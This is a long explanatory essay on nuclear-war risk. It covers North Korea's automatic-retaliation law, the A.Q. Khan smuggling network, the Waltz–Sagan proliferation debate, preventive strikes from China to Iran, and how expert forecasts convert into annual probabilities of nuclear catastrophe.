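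Kim has some reason to be afraid, because South Korea openly plans for strikes on the North's missiles and leaders. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. The clause could discourage an assassination attempt, but it could also lead North Korea to launch because of a communications failure.

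American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, and Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the following month. Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* reports that North Korea amended its constitution in March to let Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command whose members he appoints. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call" in Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*. The attack on Iran may have added urgency, but the automatic-strike clause was already more than three years old. Delegation makes retaliation more certain if Kim dies, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

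North Korea's record since 1953 is good evidence that it avoids war when its government feels reasonably secure, but almost no evidence of how it would act in a crisis in which its leaders believed they were about to die. An unprovoked attack is probably very unlikely, but early nuclear use could be likely in a war that threatened Kim's rule. That makes a limited strike on North Korea, which some American officials considered in 2017, more dangerous than its size suggests, because Kim would have to guess whether it was the start of a larger one.

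### How a Korean war could spread

Even a large North Korean nuclear attack might kill fewer than 10 million people. In a 2017 article for the website 38 North, Michael Zagurek estimated that 25 warheads fired at Seoul and Tokyo could kill about 2.1 million. The arsenal has grown since, and American nuclear retaliation would add to the deaths, but a war that drew in China or Russia would kill the most people.

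A war in Korea drew in the major powers once before, when North Korea had no nuclear weapons. North Korea invaded the South in 1950 with Soviet approval, and the United States led a force that pushed it back. As that force neared the Chinese border, China sent in hundreds of thousands of troops, while Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. China had no nuclear weapons then, and the Soviet Union had very few.

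The same commitments are largely in place today. The United States has a defence treaty with South Korea and keeps about 28,500 troops there. China has promised since 1961 to help North Korea if another state attacks it. Russia signed a similar treaty in June 2024, and North Korea has sent troops and weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia had already vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, as Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026) notes.

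American and South Korean troops might advance north to find Kim's remaining warheads. China might send its own troops to secure the same sites or to keep American forces away from its border, and the two sides could meet with little time to agree where each should stop. Missiles could widen the war faster. An American land-based missile aimed at North Korea would fly over Russia on the way, and Russian officers would have minutes to work out that Russia was not the target. The United States could avoid this danger by using submarines or bombers, but its leaders might overlook the problem in the middle of a nuclear war.

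China and Russia could also stay out. In August 2017 the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea struck first, but should intervene if the United States and South Korea tried to overthrow the North Korean government. Treaties leave room for such choices, and neither power would want to lose a city to defend Kim. If they did join in, North Korea would have triggered the wider war, but American, Russian or Chinese weapons would probably do most of the killing.

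### What forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the survey that set the 10-million threshold, asked nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) about fighting in Korea by 2030 with at least 500 military deaths. Participants also estimated how such fighting would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The table gives the median answers.

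| Conflict by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea and the United States | 4% | 1.7 | 2% | 2 |
| North Korea and South Korea | 8% | 1.6 | 3.3% | 1.4 |

The median expert initially put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, so multiplying by these figures gives 8 to 8.5 per cent. Most experts apparently expected even a war that killed hundreds of soldiers to stop well short of 10 million deaths. They disagreed a good deal, and the middle half of their multipliers ranged from 1 (no change) to 5. Only 15 superforecasters estimated each multiplier. The median participant thought another North Korean nuclear test would not change the risk, which fits the view that the tests are mostly bargaining.

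Forecasters in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) gave a 9.2 per cent chance of a conflict between the Koreas with at least 100 deaths by 2030. In the paper's model, such a conflict raises the chance that the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region from 3.8 to 19 per cent, and the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent.

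The deployments account for nearly all of that increase, since the modelled chance of an exchange is 3.4 per cent with them and 1.1 per cent without. Han wants the United States and South Korea to share nuclear weapons to strengthen deterrence, while Kim cites such plans as a reason to build more of his own. The model can't settle this dispute, because Washington would be most likely to deploy the weapons in a crisis that was already dangerous, and the higher figure may therefore partly reflect the crisis. The model also largely leaves out the way the last Korean war spread, when American and Chinese troops fought each other in North Korea.

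## What did the A.Q. Khan network spread, and what danger followed?

North Korea's 1994 freeze broke down in a dispute over enrichment equipment from Pakistan. The supplier, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had by then spent more than 25 years moving nuclear technology across borders, first into Pakistan and later out of it. He dealt mainly in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. Thousands of them working together can enrich uranium a little for power stations or much further for bombs, so a country that can enrich it for power stations has already done much of the work needed to enrich it for bombs.

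### From the Netherlands to Kahuta

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, finished his doctorate in Belgium in 1972 and joined a Dutch engineering firm. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German group that enriches uranium for power stations. Khan got at Urenco's secrets easily, according to Breivik and Toft's *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007), a study for Norway's defence research institute based on press reports and open government sources. He had only a limited clearance, but his employers let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo repeatedly and asked him to translate secret centrifuge documents, which gave him 16 days alone with them.

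India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services, and Pakistan told him to stay where he was and learn more. Dutch intelligence was already watching him, but American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could follow his activities. He left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

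The list of suppliers was as useful as the blueprints, because export laws covered complete centrifuges but few of their parts. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes to Pakistan after their government asked them not to. Even so, Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was not fully working until 1984, and Chinese technicians had spent time there in the early 1980s. A rival body, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, designed Pakistan's bomb, although many Pakistanis think Khan did.

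American policy both hindered and helped Pakistan's programme. American pressure stopped France from finishing a plant that would have let Pakistan extract plutonium, and the United States cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as an ally and waived the sanctions from 1981 to 1989. Kahuta began making weapons-grade uranium in those years.

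### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Khan was ordering about twice as many parts as Pakistan's programme needed, and had started to sell the surplus. Western intelligence agencies noticed the extra orders at the time but reportedly could not work out the reason for them. By the 1990s his associates could supply most of an enrichment plant, along with advice on running it.

Dubai was the network's main shipping and banking centre, and Buhary Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman there, organised much of the trade. Workshops in several countries each made a few kinds of part, usually without knowing what they were for, and sent them to Dubai under false paperwork. Tahir's people then repackaged them for the real customer. One Malaysian workshop took a $13 million contract for 25,000 components, and its staff told police they thought they were supplying the gas industry. The International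 Atomic Energy Agency traced the equipment Libya ordered to suppliers in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Switzerland and South Africa (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2008).

According to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*, American intelligence agencies had followed Khan for more than two decades but made little effort to break up his network. In October 2003 the agencies tracked a cargo of centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Dubai and onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya. Investigators searched the ship in an Italian port and removed the parts. They missed one crate, which Libya reported when the ship arrived.

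Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. It was already under pressure to do so, and Breivik and Toft describe the seizure as adding leverage rather than starting the process. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, then warned President Musharraf that Washington was about to go public. On 4 February 2004 Khan apologised on Pakistani television for the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest.

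### Iran: twelve years to a working centrifuge

Iran had tried to buy nuclear plants and fuel technology openly, mostly without success, and in the mid-1980s it turned to the black market. In 1987 it received drawings and some parts of two dismantled centrifuges. A second set of deliveries followed from 1994 to 1996, and inspectors concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods. When Iran complained about the quality, the network compensated it with drawings of a more advanced centrifuge at a meeting in Dubai in 1996.

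Iran told inspectors that only three researchers worked on the project until 1993 and that it first tested centrifuges successfully at the end of the 1990s. It said it began work on the advanced design only in 2002. By November 2007 it was feeding uranium gas into nearly 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Inspectors had measured enrichment of up to 4 per cent, suitable for a power station but far below weapons grade.

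The inspectors confirmed most of Iran's account of the deliveries but could not confirm its claim that the network made the first approach in 1993. They also could not say whether parts of the programme had been military from the start. Iran had a 15-page document from the network on processing uranium metal, which it said it had never requested. Iran denied receiving a weapon design, and the Pakistani government said Khan had denied supplying one.

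Nobody has established how much time Iran's purchases from the network saved. Libya is a rough comparison. It spent about ten years from the early 1980s trying to build centrifuges with a foreign expert and never got one to run. Iran had better engineers, but without the network it too would have had to invent or steal a working design. The network probably brought Iran's enrichment forward by several years, and perhaps by more than ten.

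### Libya: a factory it could not run

Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, and a Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry to use it. In 1991 Libya bought some drawings and components, then decided they were not worth what it had paid. It tried again in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and by October 2000 it had one working.

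Libya had also ordered a much larger plant, eventually asking for 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Breivik and Toft say these could have enriched enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Large numbers of parts began arriving in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. Libya also received about two tonnes of uranium gas and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Inspectors could not establish where the gas came from. Malaysian police, citing American and British intelligence, said it came from Pakistan, while others suspected North Korea.

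The inspectors found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon, and judged that it could not have made the components. They called Libya's statements about its later centrifuge orders "consistent" with the evidence, meaning that they could check them. Libya also said it had done nothing with the weapon documents, which the inspectors called only "not inconsistent" with the evidence because they had found nothing against it but had too little information to confirm it.

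The network gave Libya its first working centrifuge, but Libya never enriched any uranium. If the missing parts had arrived, its engineers would still have had to make thousands of centrifuges run together, and they had not completed even a group of nine.

### North Korea: what Pakistan admitted

International inspectors have never been able to check what North Korea bought, so the evidence comes mainly from Pakistan and American intelligence. Musharraf said in 2005 that Khan had sent centrifuges, "parts and complete", Dawn reported. After questioning Khan, Pakistan put the number at more than a dozen, according to VOA. American officials thought that was too few to make much bomb fuel but enough to copy, according to AFP (2005). An American intelligence source gave a much higher but unconfirmed figure of parts for about 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme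 until it announced one in 2009, and it showed American experts a plant the following year.

These sales gave North Korea a second way to make bomb material, uranium enrichment, which is easier to hide than a reactor and has helped its arsenal grow. North Korea did not need the sales for its first bomb because it already had plutonium, which analysts think it used in its first test in 2006.

The sales to North Korea may have done as much harm through diplomacy as through the technology itself, because the dispute over them helped push the country into expelling the inspectors who were monitoring its plutonium. The American accusation that North Korea was working on uranium enrichment was broadly right, but nobody outside the country knew how far that work had got, and the plutonium was a more immediate danger.

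### How much did Pakistan's government know?

In his televised confession Khan said "there was never ever any kind of authorization" from any official, according to the Arms Control Association. Two months earlier he had written the opposite in a letter to his wife, described in Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012). He wrote that one general had asked him to send centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran, and that another had taken a $3 million bribe from North Korea and told him to supply the country. Both versions suited him when he gave them, since he confessed in custody and received a pardon, and he wrote the letter when he expected the army to blame him.

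Khan later released a letter dated 1998, apparently from a North Korean official, that recorded the $3 million payment. The two retired officers it implicated called the story "totally false", according to The Express Tribune's *N Korea bribed Pakistan for nuclear secrets* (2011). DW's *Nuclear conspiracy* notes that the journalist who obtained the letter could not verify it.

Better evidence comes from people with less reason to protect Khan. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, but said Khan had assured him they were outdated. Two American officials recalled Beg discussing nuclear help for Iran around 1990, which he denied in at least one case. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister for part of that time, said she opposed nuclear exports, and Beg had refused her access to Kahuta. Khan could use cargo planes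 without customs checks, and his laboratory handed out brochures for nuclear products at a Pakistani arms fair in 2000.

It is therefore hard to believe that nobody senior knew. Some officers probably approved some of the sales, but there is no proof that exporting centrifuges was government policy, and Khan may have exceeded whatever permission he had. Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him. It still maintains that he acted without authority, according to NDTV's *Once Notorious 'Nuke Walmart', Pak Wins Nuclear Watchdog's Nod. India Wary*, which also reports that the IAEA praised Pakistan's nuclear security in 2026. The IAEA had reviewed the physical protection of nuclear material and sites, which would not have stopped Khan because he ran the laboratory himself.

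### How much danger did the network add?

Judging by what happened, Khan's exports added only modestly to the risk of a war that kills more than 10 million people. Libya gave up its weapons program. Iran has not tested a weapon, though its enrichment plants later became targets for attack. North Korea can build more warheads than it could have from plutonium alone, but it would have become a nuclear state without Khan's help.

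The danger looked greater at the time. Libya might have kept its programme if the *BBC China* had arrived unsearched. Khan had also tried to find other buyers. Documents that surfaced in Iraq in 1995 described a 1990 offer from him of a weapon design and help with enrichment. Iraq suspected an American trap and declined. Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* treats the documents' authenticity as unresolved. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Syria and Egypt had also received offers, without result.

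Some of what Khan sold also cannot be taken back. Inspectors found that the network's members stored much of their information electronically, including weapon designs, and that some of it was more up to date than a related document found in Iran. Investigators found blueprints for at least two kinds of weapon on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. Nobody can be sure they found every copy. But a design is little use without bomb fuel, which Khan's customers struggled to make.

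Khan's imports probably raised the risk of catastrophe more than his exports did. Pakistan had largely set plutonium aside until 1998, so its first weapons depended on Kahuta and on Chinese help. Without them, Pakistan would have gone longer without nuclear weapons, and its later crises with India might have carried little or no nuclear risk.

### Help from governments

Established nuclear powers had been helping others towards the bomb long before Khan. In *Importing the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009) lists 12 recipients of sensitive nuclear help between 1945 and 2000. He counts help as sensitive if a state assists another with weapon design, supplies a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helps build plants that could make it. Of these recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan had built weapons by 2000. The table compares the help these three received with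 Khan's exports.

| Supplier and recipient | Period | Main help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China | 1958–60 | Parts for enrichment and plutonium plants; training | First test in 1964 |
| France to Israel | 1959–65 | Reactor, plutonium plant, weapon design, training | First weapon by 1967 |
| China to Pakistan | 1981–86 | Enriched uranium, enrichment technology, weapon design | First weapon about 1990 |
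| Khan network to Iran | 1987–96 | Centrifuge parts and drawings | Enriching uranium by 2007; no weapon test |
| Khan network to Libya | 1991–2003 | Centrifuges, parts, uranium gas, weapon documents | No enriched uranium; gave up in 2003 |
| Khan network to North Korea | From about 1997 | Centrifuges, parts and drawings | Enrichment plant shown in 2010; already had plutonium |

Kroenig then compared 156 countries year by year, allowing for differences such as wealth, industry and military rivalries. States that had received sensitive help were about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as similar states that had not. Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, those that had received such help were about four times as likely. These multiples are very uncertain because so few countries have built the bomb. For the second, the standard error gives a 95 per cent range of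 about 1.1 to 17.

Suppliers may also have chosen partners that were already determined to succeed, and determination is hard to measure. Kroenig's categories are debatable too. He lists Egypt as a recipient of French help but also uses it as an example of a country that failed to find a supplier. He counts Khan's sales as help from the Pakistani state, but treating them as private smuggling would probably strengthen his result, since by his count none of Khan's three customers had a bomb in 2000.

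Another political scientist, Alex Montgomery, argued that equipment and drawings achieve little without the practical knowledge that engineers gain from running a nuclear programme. Iran's slow progress and Libya's failure support his argument, which also helps explain why governments were better suppliers than smugglers. France built Israel's reactor and trained its scientists, and Chinese technicians helped with Pakistan's enrichment plant and stayed until it worked. Khan's customers got crates of parts, some used or faulty, and occasional advice.

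Governments therefore did more than smugglers to spread the bomb, though their roles are hard to separate in Pakistan's case, because it relied on stolen designs, European companies and China. Only one of the three main government suppliers, the Soviet Union, was a superpower. Kroenig argues that powerful states usually have more to lose when others get the bomb, and are more likely to help a state that shares their enemy. Moscow helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. China later gave a weapon design to Pakistan, and some of the pages inspectors found in Libya were in Chinese.

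## Does each new nuclear state add to the danger?

The help that France, China and Khan gave other states did lasting harm only if a world with more nuclear states is more dangerous. Most people assume it is, but Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might be better. Scott Sagan has been his best-known critic.

### Waltz's case and Sagan's reply

Waltz argued that even a small nuclear arsenal deters attack, as long as some of it would survive one. An attacker gains little by taking a sliver of a nuclear state's territory, and the more it takes, the more reason the victim has to fire. A state defending its own land can also usually be expected to care more about the outcome than the state trying to take it.

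He also thought the more governments might lose, the more careful they are. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy victory, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back from war over Cuba in 1962. Nuclear weapons also make it harder to misjudge an enemy's strength. In 1906 a new British battleship, the *Dreadnought*, made older battleships obsolete, but a better missile does not stop the other side's old missiles from working.

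Waltz applied this to unstable and badly run governments too. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of a later edition of his debate with Sagan, quotes him saying that the bomb induces caution in states, "especially in weak ones". It also reports that he expected a nuclear Iraq to behave more carefully than a non-nuclear one. But he wanted the weapons to spread slowly, because sudden changes can be unsettling.

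Sagan argues that the armed forces and bureaucracies that look after nuclear weapons have habits and interests of their own. His argument does not assume that the leaders of new nuclear states are irrational. For deterrence to work, a state must not attack while its rival's arsenal is still small, both must build forces that can survive a first strike, and neither can fire by accident or without authority. Sagan thinks military organisations are bad at meeting these conditions unless civilians supervise them closely. Officers who believe war is coming often want to fight it early, they tend to prefer new weapons to the dull work of protecting old ones, and they have reasons to hide accidents. Pakistan's army has ruled the country for more than 30 years in total, so it has often had no civilian supervision.

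### What has happened since 1998

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, both men could compare their predictions with what happened there. Waltz's main prediction has held. No new nuclear state has used a nuclear weapon, and India and Pakistan have not fought another war on the scale of 1971, when India helped split Pakistan in two. Nuclear weapons have also spread slowly, as he expected. North Korea is the only new nuclear state since 1998.

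Waltz was less accurate about small wars. He thought states would have little reason to fight if they could make only small gains, but Pakistani troops seized the heights at Kargil within a year of the tests. In 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's air bases. The bomb may have made Kargil more likely, because it gave Pakistan's generals reason to think India would not respond with a full invasion.

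Kargil fits Sagan's account better. Pakistan's army planned the operation, and the prime minister may not have known what the army was doing with the country's nuclear weapons. India's accidental missile launch in 2022 is also the kind of failure Sagan expected. But nobody knows of an unauthorised nuclear launch, an accidental nuclear explosion or a stolen weapon in any of the newer nuclear states, though secrecy makes that less reassuring.

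The absence of nuclear war does not settle the argument. If the risk of nuclear war in South Asia had been 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 28 years since 1998 would still have been 57 per cent. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan "has to be right just once" and Waltz has to be right every time.

That is a little unfair to Waltz, who also expected the bomb to prevent conventional wars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that kills a million people, and that getting the bomb cuts this to 0.5 per cent. That means 15,000 fewer expected deaths a year. If a nuclear war between them would kill 20 million, the bomb saves lives on balance only if the chance of that war is below 0.075 per cent a year, or about one in 1,300. Nobody can estimate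 the risk that precisely. So Waltz could be right that the bomb saves lives on average, but the bomb would still raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe, because two states without nuclear weapons cannot fight a nuclear war with each other.

Baum and colleagues found only two papers that modelled how the spread of nuclear weapons changes the probability of nuclear war, both by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito. Most of the debate has been about how the danger arises rather than how large it is.

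### Counting hostile pairs

One simple argument is that danger rises faster than the number of nuclear states, because each new state could fight any of the others. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n states, so nine states make 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more.

But most of these pairs have nothing to fight about. Britain and France have not planned a war against each other in the nuclear age, and nobody worries about a nuclear war between Israel and India. A reasonable list of hostile pairs has seven entries:

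- Russia with the United States, Britain and France, which amount to a single confrontation between Russia and NATO
- the United States with China and with North Korea
- India with Pakistan and with China

The 2024 expert survey by Williams and colleagues used a similar list of five rivalries. It left out the rivalry between India and China but included the one between Israel and Iran, although Iran has no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can also use its weapons against a state that has none, as Russia threatened to do in Ukraine, so counting only pairs of nuclear states misses some of the danger.

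The effect of a new nuclear state therefore depends mostly on its disputes with other nuclear states. A bomb in either Brazil or Iran would create nine new pairs of nuclear states. None of Brazil's would be an obvious rivalry, but two of Iran's, with Israel and the United States, would be openly hostile from the start. If Saudi Arabia then built a bomb in response, it and Iran might become another hostile pair. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and dismantled them without ever having a nuclear-armed neighbour.

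Adding up pairs still understates the danger where rivalries are linked. India builds weapons with China in mind, Pakistan does so with India in mind, and a crisis between any two of them can alarm the third. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that several regional rivalries at once may be harder to manage than the Cold War was. Waltz himself thought two great powers were safer than several, because with two it is always clear who threatens whom. He did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to create more great powers, since only the United States and the Soviet Union had the wealth to compete at that level.

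### When China was the reckless newcomer

A state close to getting the bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack before it succeeds. Waltz described this temptation to wage preventive war. The United States considered such an attack on China before China tested a bomb, and the Soviet Union threatened one afterwards.

In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. President Kennedy said in August 1963 that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. The month before, he had told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe this episode in *Whether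 to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against a strike on China's nuclear programme. He expected China to be cautious with a small arsenal, and thought bombing would only delay the programme while making the United States look like the aggressor. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, though they agreed to sound out the Soviet government again. China tested its first bomb a month later.

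The Soviet Union came closer to attacking. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. More fighting followed on the river and, in August, in Central Asia. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Moscow asked its allies similar questions. In October, as border talks were about to start, China's leaders left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack.

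The 1969 clash is awkward for Waltz, because China had been a nuclear state for less than five years when it attacked the troops of a superpower with thousands of warheads. Michael Gerson argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that Mao meant the ambush as a limited blow to discourage Soviet pressure and did not expect such a strong response. But both sides then stepped back, as Waltz would have predicted. Soviet leaders may have feared China's few nuclear weapons, a long war against its huge army, or a hostile American reaction, and it is hard to tell which mattered most.

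If the Soviet Union had struck, it would have started the nuclear war by trying to deal with a newcomer. Counting only the newcomer's own aggression would miss that kind of danger. China, which Kennedy feared as a reckless newcomer, kept a small arsenal for decades, but its rivalry with the United States could now lead to the next great-power war. A bomb that looks like a proliferation problem in one generation can therefore belong to a leading power in the next. Robert Johnson's forecast of Chinese caution was largely correct, but it did not cover that risk.

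### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses Iraqi sources to show that Saddam Hussein responded to the raid with a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme based on enriching uranium. She argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. Iraq had made considerable progress by 1991, when its defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

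Israel's defenders can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that Syria did not rebuild a suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Syria had only one known reactor and a weak industrial base, and it was soon fighting a civil war. A strike seems to work best where the programme depends on one building and the government cannot start again, and Iran's programme in 2025 met neither condition.

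### The attacks on Iran

By June 2025 Iran had several enrichment sites, thousands of centrifuges and engineers who could build more. It also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which would take little more work to bring to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. If enriched further, that was enough for ten bombs by the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

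On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, and President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated".

It also ended most inspections. IAEA staff had been visiting Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, but Iran has since kept them out of every bombed site. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, this time starting a much longer war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that they hit nuclear facilities again. A June memorandum would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*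 (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July.

In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council. Iran says it would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* reports that by the start of December Trump was saying he no longer wanted an agreement, while an American naval blockade continued.

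The IAEA told its members on 13 November that it did not know where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of most enriched uranium was, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the agency has also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The agency had earlier said it believed that more than 200 kilograms of the most enriched material, enough for four or five bombs, remained at one site. In 2025 Iran also told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

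The attacks have probably increased the time Iran would need to build a large arsenal and made it harder for outsiders to know whether it is building a small one. As of December 2026, Iran had not tested a weapon or announced that it had one. If the war leaves a hostile government in place with some of the uranium, its leaders will have a stronger motive to build a bomb than they had in early 2025. Bombing could still stop them, but perhaps only if Israel and the United States are willing to keep doing it.

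No state has used a nuclear weapon in this war, and a nuclear catastrophe that killed 10 million people would most likely involve a larger power. American officials told CBS that Russia was giving Iran intelligence on American positions. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reports that Trump played this down in late November and said that for him involvement "would mean shooting". Sharing intelligence falls well short of a superpower war, but it shows how an attempt to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons can bring the superpowers closer to one.

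### What experts would make of a new bomb

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if a new actor got a nuclear weapon by 2030. The median answers below are from a survey completed before the 2025 attacks.

| Who gets a weapon by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
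|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-state group | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Iran | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Any other state | 1% | 1.3 | 5% | 1.2 |

If the risk starts at the experts' median forecast of 5 per cent, an Iranian bomb would raise it to 7.5 per cent, a bomb in another state to 6.5 per cent and a terrorist bomb to 10 per cent. But the experts thought Iran was 25 times as likely as a terrorist group to get a bomb. Multiplying each increase by the chance of getting a bomb gives about 0.6 percentage points for Iran and 0.05 for terrorists. The comparison is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

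The multipliers also don't isolate the effect of the bomb itself. A participant who learned that Iran would have a weapon by 2030 might conclude that diplomacy had failed, or that another war was likely, and raise the forecast for those reasons. The experts' answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 1.1 to 3 for Iran and from 1.2 to 10 for a non-state group.

### Terrorists with a bomb

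Some groups have tried to get nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, looked for warheads in Russia and for uranium in Australia. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in the 1990s, and Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in August 2001. Neither group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb.

Past forecasts were gloomier than what has happened since. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed 79 specialists, whose median forecast was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry one out. No attack came, but the forecast may still have been reasonable, since it implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

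A crude bomb in a large city might kill a few hundred thousand people, far fewer than 10 million. The doubling of risk in the survey therefore has to come mostly from the war that might follow if the country attacked blamed an enemy government. If a bomb went off in Mumbai, India's leaders would probably suspect Pakistan long before anyone had traced the material.

More nuclear states mean more places from which a group could steal a weapon, and many specialists worry about Pakistan because it has both militants and a growing arsenal. But Russia and the United States hold by far the largest stocks of bomb material, and the best-known thefts were from Soviet stocks. In 1994 Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague, probably from a Russian laboratory.

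## How likely is nuclear war each year, and between whom?

The specialists whom Senator Lugar's office surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack at 20 per cent within ten years. The experts of 2024 put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 5 per cent by 2045. These forecasts cover different lengths of time, but a simple conversion makes up for that. Suppose P is the chance of at least one event in n years, and every year carries the same risk. The annual probability p is then:

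p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 5 per cent chance over about 20 years is about 0.25 per cent a year, or one in 400. The Lugar figure is 2.2 per cent a year. When the total probability is small, dividing it by the number of years gives almost the same answer as the exact calculation.

The formula treats all years alike, but an annual probability is an average over many quiet years and a few very dangerous ones. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the nuclear risk of the 66 years from 1955. The formula also cannot correct for differences in what the questions counted. The Lugar question covered any nuclear attack, while the 2024 question required more than 10 million deaths.

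### The historical base rate

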